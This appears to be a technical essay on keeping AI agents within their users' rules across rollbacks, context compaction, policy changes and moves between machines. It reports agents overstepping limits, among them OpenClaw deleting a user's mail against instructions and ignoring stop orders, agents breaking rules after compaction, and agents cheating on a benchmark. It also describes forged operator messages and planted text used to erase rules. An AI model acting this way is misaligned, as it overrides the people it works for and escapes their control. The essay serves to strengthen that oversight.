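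The first step is difficult because a query that finds no deployment doesn't prove that none is coming. In Li's tests, when a timed-out request was still in progress, even the strongest models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. Many had checked, found nothing and resent the request before the first one took effect. If the service guarantees a maximum processing time, the harness can wait that long and then check. Otherwise, as after a crash, it should resend with the original key or ask a person.

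Withdrawing the approval may not stop a pending deployment either. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes services that check authority when they accept a request from those that check when the action takes effect. Only a service that checks when the action takes effect would detect the withdrawal.

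In the last step, *replay* means going through the same work again and reusing the recorded results of outside actions. A fork may act differently, so it needs its own approvals. The terms need care because LangGraph's "replay" runs those actions again. For A-12, the choice works out as follows:

| Ledger entry | Replay | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Used, with a result | Give the agent the saved result and send nothing | Ask for a new approval before any deployment |
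| Started, with no result | Find out what happened, or resend with key A-12 | Find out what happened before the new branch starts |
| Unused | Confirm the build's hash, then use A-12 once | Leave A-12 with the original branch and ask for a new approval |

The developer only wanted to fix the release notes, so replay is the right choice. When the agent reaches the deployment step again, the harness finds A-12, confirms that the build and target match, and returns "version 12 live at 10:05". The agent moves on to the notes without deploying anything. If the agent requests a different build this time, perhaps because the model planned the work differently, the harness refuses and asks whether the developer meant to fork.

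Rolling back the agent doesn't remove version 12 from production. Putting version 11 back is a new deployment that needs its own approval and ledger entry, and it doesn't undo some consequences, such as orders that customers placed while version 12 was live. Zhu and colleagues treat such repairs as separate actions that can themselves fail, and they keep the original action in the history.

Agents that rewind themselves, as in AgentRewind, may have no person available to choose a checkpoint. A reasonable limit is to let the agent return freely to any checkpoint after its last outside effect and require a person's decision to go back further. The release agent could then retry its release notes repeatedly from the 10:06 checkpoint, but a person would have to decide whether it could return to 10:00.

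A harness can make more rollbacks harmless by delaying the agent's effects on outside systems. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back irreversible actions until the agent's work reaches a commit point, and discards them if the work fails first. *Cordon* (2026) adds a check at that point against the user's current intentions, the agent's authority and the policy in force. Delaying works well for emails to customers, since the agent rarely needs an immediate answer, but less well for a deployment whose result the agent has to inspect before it can continue.

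## Keeping rules when the conversation is summarised

Compaction replaces older messages with a summary, so it tends to remove the developer's oldest instructions, whereas a rollback removes the most recent ones. A rule that appears only in the replaced messages stays in force only if the summary includes it.

### How compaction works

A model can read a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Some current models accept about a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but an agent that reads files and test output all day can still fill that. Most harnesses start compaction when the window is 90 to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. It usually works like this:

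1. The harness asks a model, normally the one doing the work, to summarise the session so far.
2. The model writes a summary of the goal, the progress and the next steps.
3. The harness builds a new input from the system prompt, the summary and sometimes the latest messages.
4. The agent continues from this shorter input.

As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, information that the summary omits no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session.

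Resuming a session doesn't restore a rule that the summary left out. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads only the last summary and the messages it didn't cover. Suppose the release agent's developer typed "ask before deleting anything" on Friday morning, and a compaction that afternoon dropped the sentence. On Monday, Claude Code correctly restores Friday evening's conversation. Comparing the agent's state before and after the weekend wouldn't detect the loss, because the rule was already missing on Friday evening.

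A summary can also add things that never happened. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes Claude Code summaries that recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results, and later sessions accepted those results. A summary, like the agent's other notes, is therefore not evidence that the user approved anything.

### Why summaries drop rules

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task. The model can continue without a rule such as "don't touch the billing module", though it may then do the task wrongly.

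This is a hypothesis, but it fits the study's data from 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries omitted 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out a missing feature requirement from the files it has already written, but those files won't show that the user wanted the billing module left alone. Language models did the labelling, and a second model put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%.

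A summariser can drop rules even when instructed to keep them. Salle and colleagues also ran agents on ProgramBench, a test in which an agent rebuilds an existing program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access and no wrapping the original in new code. Although the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average.

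A more capable agent can't repair the omission afterwards. *KVMem* (2026) explains why. Because a summary discards information, two different conversations can produce the same summary. If one contained "ask before deleting anything" and the other didn't, an agent that has only the summary can't tell which conversation it came from. A longer summary reduces the risk, but the summariser would still have to know in advance which sentences will matter. The deletion rule may not matter until hours later, when the agent first has a reason to delete something.

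Teams can easily miss these losses if they judge compaction by whether the agent finishes its work. In tests by Salle and colleagues, compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference to task scores for the two models with million-token windows.

### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known case involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers to handle email and other chores. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that OpenClaw had started deleting messages in Yue's inbox. Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox and then let it work on the real one, according to the Fortune column *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

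Yue had asked for suggestions about what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Tom's Hardware, Yue twice ordered the agent to stop, in different words, then ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

Yue attributes this to compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that the real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", which lost the original instruction. She had also tried beforehand to remove every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files, but wasn't sure whether one remained. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop that she sent after the deletions had begun.

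In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could have this effect. Their agent ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b and had an inbox, tools for reading and deleting mail, and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent the agent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

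The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of them (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the instruction remained. This makes Yue's explanation plausible, although it can't confirm what happened on Yue's computer.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. One summary they examined had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, so a restored rule may conflict with a summary that describes the forbidden action as the next step.

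### Measurements on seven models

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect more broadly. In each test session, the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and then did harmless work. The harness then compacted the conversation, and the user asked for something the rule forbade. Software checked whether the agent's tool call broke the rule.

Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models under seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in total, or 189 per condition. Four of the conditions show the main result:

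| Condition | Episodes in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The conversation never contained the rule | 47% |
| The full conversation, including the rule | 0% |
| One compaction | 30% |
| One compaction, with the harness putting the rule back | 0% |

The violations depended on whether the summary included the rule. For five of the models, Chen had another model check each summary for the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary included it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Some of these episodes contained planted text that tried to get the rule removed. In a separate test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen deleted it from a summary, and in none when Chen put it back. The same model obeyed the rule in a long conversation that Chen did not summarise, so length alone was not the cause.

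Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on deploying outside one region, where they rose by 50 percentage points. Violations rose by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, because models often follow these norms without being instructed to. A team that tests compaction only with obviously dangerous requests could therefore wrongly conclude that its agent will still follow the organisation's own rules.

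How well a rule holds also depends on where the harness puts it. In tests on three models, violations didn't increase when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. They rose by 50 points when it was in a user's instruction, 45 when it was in the agent's memory and 33 when it was in a tool's output. In Claude Code, a rule passed only in Friday's launch flags can still disappear, because compaction rebuilds the system prompt.

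To separate the summariser from the agent, Chen had three models write summaries for one another. Each figure is the share of 15 runs in which the agent broke the rule:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

In Chen's table, changing the summariser moves the violation rate by up to 51 points, averaged across the rows, while changing the agent moves it by up to 26. This supports a weaker claim than Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent, since both have an effect. Salle and colleagues also found that summaries written by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three ProgramBench rules, against 2.73 for those written by GPT-5.3-Codex. A team that uses a cheaper model for summaries should therefore check which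 rules that model leaves out.

Every episode ended with a forbidden request and Chen kept the summaries short, so the 30% figure does not estimate how often deployed agents break rules. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that included the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%.

The problem also appeared with the memory components of existing frameworks. In 20 runs with each component, agents using DeepSeek broke the rule 65% of the time with a summarising step in LangGraph, 95% with LangMem, LangChain's memory library, and 100% with an AutoGen component that keeps only the most recent messages. An attacker can also write text in a web page or file to make a summariser omit a rule, so the harness should treat everything it summarises as untrusted.

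### Repeated compaction

A long session may go through compaction many times. *CliffCompaction* (2026) notes that harnesses commonly fold each old summary into the next, producing a summary of summaries. If one summary leaves out a rule, later summarisers don't receive it.

In the ProgramBench runs, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, rising to 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Some agents cheated in these runs, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started. Chen's test measured behaviour directly, and violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

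*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) measured how many safety rules survive repeated summarisation. The study took 20 real agent configurations from public code repositories and compressed them by half in each round, using Claude Code's compaction prompt with the model Sonnet 4.6. After one round 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds 10%. If every round had kept 53% of the remaining rules, only about 4% would have been left after five, so the rules that survived the first round were somewhat more durable than the rest.

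These figures describe the summariser, not what a Claude Code user would experience. The researchers compressed the rule files themselves, whereas Claude Code reloads the main one from disk. They also truncated outputs to the size limit before counting the rules, which may have removed some that the model had kept.

*CliffCompaction* proposes summarising only the messages since the last compaction, so that no text passes through the summariser twice. But this method carries nothing forward directly from earlier summaries, so a rule from the start of the session would last only as long as the agent happened to repeat it.

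### Pinning a rule outside the summary

The harness can *pin* a rule by storing its exact words in a separate register and adding them to the model's input after every compaction, so the rule doesn't depend on the summariser.

```python
def compact(history, register):
    summary = summarise(history.older)
    rules = [r.exact_words for r in register if r.in_force()]
    return [system_prompt, summary, rules, history.recent]
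```

In Chen's tests, pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models. It added about 47 tokens per compaction, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token conversation. It also didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted conversation. Placing the relevant rule among 15 others made no difference.

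Agents broke a pinned rule in 17% of runs when a recent message posed as an update from the operator and claimed to replace the pinned rules. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced this to 10%. Chen argues that a model can't reliably tell a genuine update from a forged one if both arrive as text in its input. The harness should therefore accept changes to the register only through a separate control, such as a settings page that the agent can't reach. This protects the register, though the model may still act on the forged message.

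The harness also has to recognise which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and copy any rule into a register. In their main tests, ordinary summaries kept 17% of the rules on average, while the register kept over 90%. With summaries alone, a model choosing between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it was right about 54% of the time, little better than guessing. Adding the register raised this to between 93% and 96%.

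As Wang and colleagues describe it, this extractor only adds rules. A working harness also needs to remove them, or "don't push" would stay pinned after the developer lifted the ban. Each entry should therefore record who set the rule, when, and what would end it.

Extractors also miss rules that aren't phrased as commands. Zerhoudi and colleagues rewrote 50 safety rules as plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". GPT-5.4 mini recognised 62% of them as constraints, and a search for words such as "never" and "must" found none. The model recognised 90% when asked whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe. A developer who tells the release agent that "the auditors are still working in the billing database" is stating such a rule. If users could see the list of pinned rules, they could add any that the extractor missed.

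People whose harness has no register can slightly improve a rule's chances of surviving summarisation by changing how they word it. In one set of tests by Wang and colleagues, calling a rule an important constraint raised its survival rate from 9% to 22% with one summarising prompt and from 24% to 38% with another. Repeating the rule also helped, up to a point.

### Reloading rules from files

Writing a rule in a file that the harness reloads has much the same effect as pinning it. VelvetShark, an OpenClaw maintainer's site, advises users to put lasting rules in `MEMORY.md` or `AGENTS.md` because these files survive compaction, while instructions in the chat do not.

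Anthropic recommends putting rules that must persist in the `CLAUDE.md` file in a project's main folder. Claude Code also supports `CLAUDE.md` files in subfolders and rules that apply only to certain paths. But it loads these into the conversation when the model reads or edits a matching file, so compaction summarises them along with everything else. A rule for the billing folder may therefore be missing when the agent plans its next change there after compaction.

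Ordinary notes are even less reliable. After compaction, Claude Code re-reads up to five files the agent has used, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the model receives only its path. Claude Code also restores skills (reusable sets of instructions), but it shortens long ones and may cut off a rule.

Files also outlast the session. If the developer adds "don't deploy until the audit ends" to `CLAUDE.md`, every later session will load it until somebody removes it. A temporary rule is better kept in a register that records when the rule ends.

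### Turning a rule into a check

An agent may not follow a rule even when the rule is pinned or reloaded. In the inbox experiment, the agent sometimes deleted mail even after the researchers had repeated the instruction. A check in the harness examines the tool call without relying on the conversation, so compaction can't affect it.

The check has to cover the method the agent uses. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of Yue's chat that shows OpenClaw managing the mailbox with terminal commands. A harness that required approval only for calls to a "delete email" tool would have missed those commands. It would have been safer to give the agent a login that could read mail but not delete it, and to have a separate program carry out the deletions Yue approved.

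For each rule, a builder or user can decide as follows:

1. *Try to write the rule as a yes-or-no test on a tool call.* The test may use the call's arguments and any facts the harness can look up, such as a list of approvals.
2. *If that works, enforce the test in code.* Look for other ways to produce the same effect, and block them with a sandbox or a login that has fewer permissions.
3. *If the test covers only part of the rule, enforce that part and pin the full wording.*
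4. *If no test is possible, pin the rule.* When a violation would be hard to reverse, also limit the agent's access or have a person review the result.

| Rule | Test on a tool call | Where to keep the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Never email anyone outside the company" | Does every recipient have a company address? | Code |
| "Don't spend more than $100" | Would this purchase take the total above $100? | Code, with a running total stored outside the conversation |
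| "Don't delete mail until I tell you to" | Has the user approved deleting these messages? | Code, plus a read-only login |
| "Ask before deleting anything" | Is this a known deletion command? | Code for those commands, and a pin for the rest |
| "Check with me before any big redesign" | None, because "big" is a matter of judgement | Pin |

The exact wording of a test matters. For example, a test of the spending rule that is applied to each purchase separately would allow ten $90 purchases.

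Pinning a rule is still useful when code enforces it, because the model can then plan around the rule instead of repeatedly requesting forbidden actions. If the pin is missing, the harness can put the rule back into the model's input by quoting it when rejecting a call.

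## Applying a policy that changed while the agent was stopped

Compaction can't remove a check that the harness enforces in code, but the check uses the rules it last loaded, which may be out of date. Suppose the release agent's company publishes its rules for agents through a central policy service. The rules have a *policy version*, a number that goes up by one with every change. Under version 41, agents may upload packages to the company's public download server. The developer stops the agent on Friday, and the harness saves the session with a copy of version 41. On Saturday an administrator revokes the upload permission and publishes version 42. If the harness resumes the session on Monday with its saved copy of the rules, the agent can still upload.

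### Stale reads and session guarantees

Loading version 41 on Monday is a *stale read*, a read that returns an old value although a newer one exists. Stale reads are common in systems that keep the same data on several servers, because a change takes time to reach every copy. Terry, Demers and colleagues (1994), in *Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data*, studied them while building a storage system at Xerox for portable computers that were often offline. They defined four guarantees that hold within a session, by which they mean the series of reads and writes that an application makes. Two of them matter to a developer who tightens a rule and then resumes an agent:

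- *Read your writes*: every read reflects all the changes already made in the same session. If the developer bans uploads at 9:00 and resumes the agent at 9:01, the harness must not load its rules from a server that lacks the ban.
- *Monotonic reads*: no read reflects an older state than an earlier read did. Once the harness has loaded version 42, a refresh from a slower server must not bring back version 41.

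Terry and colleagues give the example of Grapevine, an early system that kept copies of its data on many servers. Users who had just changed their password sometimes got an "invalid password" response because the login program had contacted a server that had not yet received the new password. That server would presumably still have accepted the old password, which is a more serious fault if the user changed it for security reasons.

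Terry and colleagues solved this by giving each user one session that lasts as long as the account, across logouts and reboots. An agent needs something similar, because Jepsen's *Monotonic Reads* limits the guarantee to reads by the same process, and a resumed agent runs in a new process. The harness therefore has to save the highest policy version it has seen. For read-your-writes, the settings page could return version number 42 when the developer saves the ban, and the resume command could pass that number on as a minimum. In Terry and colleagues' design, a system that can't meet a guarantee reports this to the application, so the harness can fail closed when it receives the error.

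Neither guarantee covers the administrator's change on Saturday, because the agent's session had read only version 41 and the administrator published version 42 from a different session. A harness that kept reading version 41 forever would satisfy both.

### The new enemy problem

Google faced this gap with shared documents. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores permissions for Drive, Photos, YouTube and other Google services. The system is designed partly to prevent the *new enemy problem*. For example, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text. If a server checks Bob's access against a copy of the list from before the removal, Bob can read the new text.

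An agent can be in Bob's position. Suppose the administrator revokes the agent's access to a folder on Saturday, and a colleague then stores customer records there because the agent can no longer open it. If the agent resumes with Friday's rules, it can read those records.

Zanzibar prevents this by recording a moment and requiring later checks to be at least that fresh:

1. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a token, called a *zookie*, that encodes the time of the check.
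2. The document service stores the token and the text in a single write.
3. When Bob tries to read the text, the service sends the token with its question.
4. Zanzibar answers from permissions at least as recent as the token.

Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved the text, so the times are in this order:

*t*(removal) < *t*(token) ≤ *t*(check)

Any check that meets the requirement therefore takes the removal into account. The method depends on timestamps that put related events in the right order even when they happen in different data centres. Zanzibar gets these timestamps from Spanner, Google's global database.

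"At least as recent" is a weaker requirement than "the latest", and it is much faster to meet. Google keeps copies of the permission data in more than 30 locations. Zanzibar can usually answer a check from a nearby copy if the token is more than ten seconds old, while a newer token often requires a request to another region. Checks with older tokens are about a hundred times as common as checks with newer ones. In a sample week, half of the checks with older tokens took about 3 milliseconds or less and 95% took about 11 milliseconds or less, even at the slowest times. Google measured this at its own servers, so a distant client would wait longer. Even so, such a check before every tool call would hardly slow an agent that spends seconds on each model reply.

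A harness can borrow the method by storing a policy version with each resource. If the folder's record contains version 42, a harness with version 41 must refresh its rules before the agent reads the files. But a resource that nobody has changed since the revocation still has an old version number, so an outdated copy of the rules would pass the check. The harness should therefore fetch the latest policy version on resume, as Google's services do when a user changes a document.

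### Three designs on the same Monday

In the upload example, the policy service and the saved session diverge on Saturday:

| Time | Event | Policy service | Agent's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 17:00 | The harness saves the session | 41 | 41 |
| Saturday 11:00 | The administrator revokes the upload permission | 42 | 41 |
| Monday 9:00 | The developer resumes the agent | 42 | Depends on the design |
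| Monday 9:20 | The agent tries to upload a package | 42 | Depends on the design |

A harness could use the saved copy, read the policy again on resume, or check it before every action. To separate the last two designs, suppose instead that the administrator had published version 42 at 9:10 on Monday, when the agent was already running. The outcomes at 9:20 would be:

| Design | Version 42 published on Saturday | Version 42 published on Monday at 9:10 |
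|---|---|---|
| Use the saved copy | The agent uploads the package | The agent uploads the package |
| Re-read on resume | The harness refuses | The agent uploads the package |
| Re-check at every action | The harness refuses | The harness refuses |

Re-reading the policy on resume is enough for an agent that runs for a few minutes, but one that runs for days after each resume also needs to check the policy again while it runs.

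Even checking permission before every action will not catch a revocation that arrives during a large upload, unless the download server checks again before it publishes the file.

The harness should also save the policy version with each approval. If the version has changed when the agent resumes, the harness has to test the approved action against the new rules. The change alone doesn't invalidate the approval, since most policy changes are unrelated to the approved action and a newer policy isn't always stricter.

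### Leases

A harness that checks every action must contact the policy service each time. A *lease* reduces the number of requests by letting the harness reuse an answer for *T* seconds. If the administrator revokes a permission during that period, the old permission stays in effect for at most *T* seconds. A lease also suits an agent that stops and starts, because the harness must check again after any pause longer than *T*.

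*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep local copies of files. In that design, the server delays a change to a file until every leaseholder agrees or the leases run out. The same rule would delay revoking a permission, so a policy service should publish the change at once and treat the old permission as possibly still in use until *T* seconds have passed.

Their formula for the load on the server also works for permissions. If *N* agents each make *R* checks per second, the service handles this many messages per second:

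2*NR* / (1 + *RT*)

Each request covers one check and, on average, the next *RT* checks, and the 2 counts the request and the reply. As an illustration, suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each attempt an action at random intervals, every five seconds on average, so *R* is 0.2:

| Lease term *T* | Messages per second | Longest a revoked permission survives | Agents interrupted by a two-minute outage |
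|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (check every action) | 400 | Only for an action already under way | All |
| 10 seconds | 133 | 10 seconds | All |
| 1 minute | 31 | 1 minute | All |
| 5 minutes | 7 | 5 minutes | 39% |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 1 hour | 3% |

In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, each computer read files 0.864 times per second, and a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to 10% of its level without leases. In the table, the same lease leaves a third of the traffic because the agents act less often and so reuse each answer fewer times.

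The best reason to choose a long lease for permissions is availability, since only the longer leases let many agents keep working through a short outage. Reducing load is a weak reason, because even 400 messages per second is far below the more than 10 million requests per second that Zanzibar handles. A harness can use different lease lengths for different actions, such as five minutes for reading project files and zero for uploads and deployments.

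The harness should start counting the lease term when it sends the request, because the answer is already slightly old when it arrives. It also needs a clock that keeps running while the computer sleeps. If the timer stops when the developer closes the laptop, a five-minute lease from Friday could still be valid on Monday. Gray and Cheriton also shorten each lease by a margin to allow for differences between clocks.

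### When the policy service cannot be reached

If the lease has expired and the policy service doesn't respond, the harness can't check whether somebody has tightened the rules. A better-designed service wouldn't remove this uncertainty. *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees* explains that if every working server must keep responding during a network split, a system can still provide monotonic reads but not read-your-writes. A disconnected harness can therefore avoid going back from version 42 to 41, but it can't confirm that 42 is still the latest.

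In outline, the check could look like this:

```python
def may_run(action, session):
    if action.irreversible or session.lease_expired():
        try:
            policy = service.read_latest()
        except Unreachable:
            return session.offline_rules.allow(action)
        if policy.version < session.version:
            return False              # an old copy
        session.save(policy)          # starts a new lease
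    return session.policy.allows(action)
```

The `offline_rules` are a short list that the organisation writes in advance. They should keep every known restriction in force, however old, and let permissions lapse. A reasonable list would let the agent edit a disposable copy of the code and run tests in a sandbox without network access. It would forbid uploads, deployments and messages to people. The harness can save the agent's work, retry the service at intervals and show the developer which actions are waiting.

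Refusing can prolong the outage when the company needs the agent to repair it. A named person could then grant a specific permission that expires after, say, 30 minutes and is recorded on a system the agent can't change. This is slower than letting the agent continue under the old rules, but it makes somebody responsible for the decision.

How often this question arises depends on how reliable the policy service is. Pang and colleagues made high availability a goal for Zanzibar because Google's services would have to deny access whenever they got no answer from it. Over three years, Zanzibar was available more than 99.999% of the time, with less than two minutes of global downtime per quarter. A company that runs its policy service on a single machine will see many more refusals, so it has more reason to allow long leases for low-risk actions.

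### How policy changes reach Claude Code

According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, Claude Code fetches an organisation's settings at startup and then every hour. If it has a copy from an earlier session, it applies most of that copy immediately and fetches the current settings in the background. If the fetch fails, it continues with the old copy and, in interactive sessions, shows a warning.

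If the company delivered its upload ban this way, the agent could start on Monday under version 41 and receive version 42 moments later. If the network was down, version 41 would stay in force with no time limit. Hourly polling therefore resembles a one-hour lease only when the network works, because a lease makes an old permission unusable after an hour even during an outage.

If an administrator turns on `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, Claude Code waits at startup until it has fetched the current settings, and exits if the fetch fails, so nobody can start a session while Anthropic's server is unreachable. The setting applies only at startup, so a session that is already running may still take up to an hour to receive a change.

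By default, a machine that has never fetched the settings, such as a new or temporary one, is less protected than a machine with an old copy. Claude Code may open the first session before the fetch finishes. If the fetch fails, it runs without the server's rules but still applies any rules the organisation has installed on the machine. Administrators can avoid this by installing the `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting on the machine itself.

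Until the server confirms the settings, Claude Code withholds the values in its old copy for network proxies, server addresses and login credentials, because an outdated or altered value could send the request for new settings to the wrong place. Any harness that keeps a copy of its policy should likewise prevent that copy from controlling how it checks for a newer one.

Changes also reach running sessions at different speeds. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, most take effect without a restart, but a new hook from the server takes effect only after the developer accepts it in an interactive session. An administrator who needs to stop uploads quickly should therefore use a deny rule instead of a blocking hook.

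Before version 2.1.251, a session with automatic approval turned on (auto mode) kept it until the session ended, even if an administrator had disabled the mode for the whole organisation, so a developer who left a session open for a week could have kept the permission all week. Anthropic says that in later versions the session leaves auto mode and displays a message when the setting arrives.

The fix doesn't help a process that is still running older code. Organisations can set a minimum version of Claude Code, but this prevents outdated copies from starting without ending open sessions. After revoking something important, an administrator should ask developers to restart old sessions.

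### Revocation in Agent libOS

A checkpoint can contain many permissions, and the harness has to check each of them against what has happened since. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research system that does this when it forks an agent from a checkpoint. The system removes permissions that have expired or been revoked since the checkpoint, along with those that have a limited number of uses, which the fork would otherwise duplicate. It then limits the remaining permissions to the authority that the original agent has now.

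Agent libOS also checks permissions again immediately before each action that leaves the system. Some permissions are tied to a number that acts as a version number for part of the rules. For example, the system keeps a list of the places where agents may send data, and every edit to the list raises its number. If a person approves sending one sensitive file, the approval records the current number and becomes invalid when that number changes. This is simple and safe, but an edit to an unrelated entry would also cancel the approval, and the person would have to give it again.

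Zhang tested the system on 33 scripted tasks. The complete system carried out 119 actions, all authorised. When Zhang switched off the reduction of permissions on forking, 1 of 120 actions was unauthorised. Because the tasks were scripted, the tests confirm that the mechanism stopped a forbidden action but don't measure how often a real agent would attempt one.

### Detecting an old state presented as the latest

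A saved session might be out of date. Someone could replace Friday's file with Thursday's, deliberately or by accident when restoring a backup, and return the agent to its state before the developer added a restriction. A digital signature doesn't reveal this, because Thursday's file is also genuine. Parno, Lorch and colleagues (2011), in *Memoir*, call the deliberate version a *rollback attack*, and give the example of an attacker who returns a password checker to its state before a password change.

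Special hardware can protect a program while it runs, but someone can replace the program's stored state with an older version while the power is off, as Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025) note in *TEE Is Not a Healer*. The program needs some record that no one can roll back.

A *monotonic counter* provides one. It is a number in protected storage that can only go up. Each time the program saves its state, it raises the counter and includes the new value in the file. If the counter is at 7 when the program starts and the file contains 6, the file is old.

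With this protection, a crash can leave the program unable to restart. Suppose the program raises the counter to 8, and the computer fails before the program writes the new file. The newest file contains 7, which doesn't match the counter, so the program will not start from any file it has.

Memoir avoids the lockout by storing a short summary of all the requests that the program has received. After a crash, the program can repeat its last request from the previous state but can't replace it with a different one. The program has to be deterministic so that the repeated request gives the same result and an attacker gains nothing by causing the crash. Language models aren't normally deterministic, but the part of a harness that records restrictions, policy versions and used approvals is ordinary software and can be.

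Parno and colleagues also had to work around slow hardware. The security chips in ordinary computers needed to support only one counter increase every five seconds. Their protected memory lasted for about 100,000 writes, which a program writing once a second would use up in less than 28 hours. One version of Memoir writes to this memory only twice each time the computer starts, but needs a backup power supply.

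Several computers can keep the counter for one another instead. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues built such a system in *ROTE* (2017) and showed that an attacker could defeat it only by resetting every participating machine. Matetic's 2017 conference slides on the system give a delay of only 1 to 2 milliseconds per update on a fast network.

A company with a policy service could use a simpler version of this. Each time the harness saves a session, it sends the new save number to the service through an account the agent can't access. On resume, it compares the file's save number with the highest one on record. If the file is one number ahead because a crash interrupted the update, the harness can ask the developer to confirm it. The harness should accept an older file only through an explicit rollback command, which lets the developer return to an earlier checkpoint while keeping newer restrictions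 in force.

The harness has to check both the save number and the policy version, because Friday's file can be the latest save and still contain version 41 of the policy.

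## Moving a session between a local machine and a remote one

Even the latest copy of a saved session, with the current policy version, can have the wrong constraints for the machine that opens it. Many constraints refer to something outside the session, such as a folder, a user account or a network. When the release agent moves from the developer's laptop to a cloud machine, those things change but the wording of the constraints stays the same.

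### What changes with the machine

In each of these examples, the constraint is still written down after the move but no longer has its effect:

| What changes | How a constraint stops working |
|---|---|
| File paths | A rule denies reads of `/Users/sam/keys`, but the cloud machine keeps the keys in `/home/user/keys` |
| User identity | File permissions keep the agent's account out of a folder, but the cloud harness runs commands as root |
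| Credentials | The developer told the agent to use the read-only database login, but the same variable now holds an administrator's password |
| Network rules | The ban on uploads relied on the office firewall, which doesn't cover the cloud machine |
| Sandbox type | A custom profile for the macOS sandbox does nothing on Linux |
| Settings files | `CLAUDE.md` mentions a deny rule on the database, but that rule was in a personal file on the laptop |
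| Connected tools | A rule denies the `psql` command, but the agent now reaches the database through a connector |
| Who can answer | A rule requires a question before each deletion, but a script on the cloud machine answers every question with "yes" |

Allow rules can go wrong in the same way. A rule that lets `./test.sh` run without a prompt may have been safe for the script on the laptop, but the cloud machine may have a different branch's version of it.

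Before the agent starts, the harness can list every deny rule that matches no file, host or tool on the new machine. It should show these rules to the developer but keep them in force, because a rule may protect a file that doesn't exist yet.

### Viewing a session from another device

A developer who only wants to follow the agent from a phone doesn't need to move the session. Claude Code's Remote Control connects a phone or browser to a session on the developer's machine. Anthropic calls the web and mobile interfaces "a window into that local session". The process, files and tools remain on that machine, so the constraints do too, but the machine has to stay on.

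With Remote Control, a developer's answer can go to the wrong conversation. If somebody at the laptop switches to another conversation with `/resume`, anything typed on the phone now goes there, but the phone doesn't receive that conversation's title or earlier messages. A "yes, go ahead" meant for one task could then authorise another.

The `claude remote-control` command, which serves sessions to other devices, doesn't pass on general flags placed before it. If dropping a flag might change what the sessions can do, as with `--settings`, the command won't start and names the flag, whereas an ordinary resume drops the same flag and continues.

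### Sending work to the cloud

According to Anthropic, the terminal version of Claude Code can't push an existing session to the cloud, although the desktop app has a "Continue in cloud" option. The terminal command `claude --cloud` starts a new session from a task description. For complex tasks, Anthropic suggests planning locally, committing the plan to the repository and starting a cloud session to carry it out. That session has the plan but not the local conversation, so a rule given in that conversation, such as "ask before deleting anything", carries over only if someone wrote it into the plan or another committed file.

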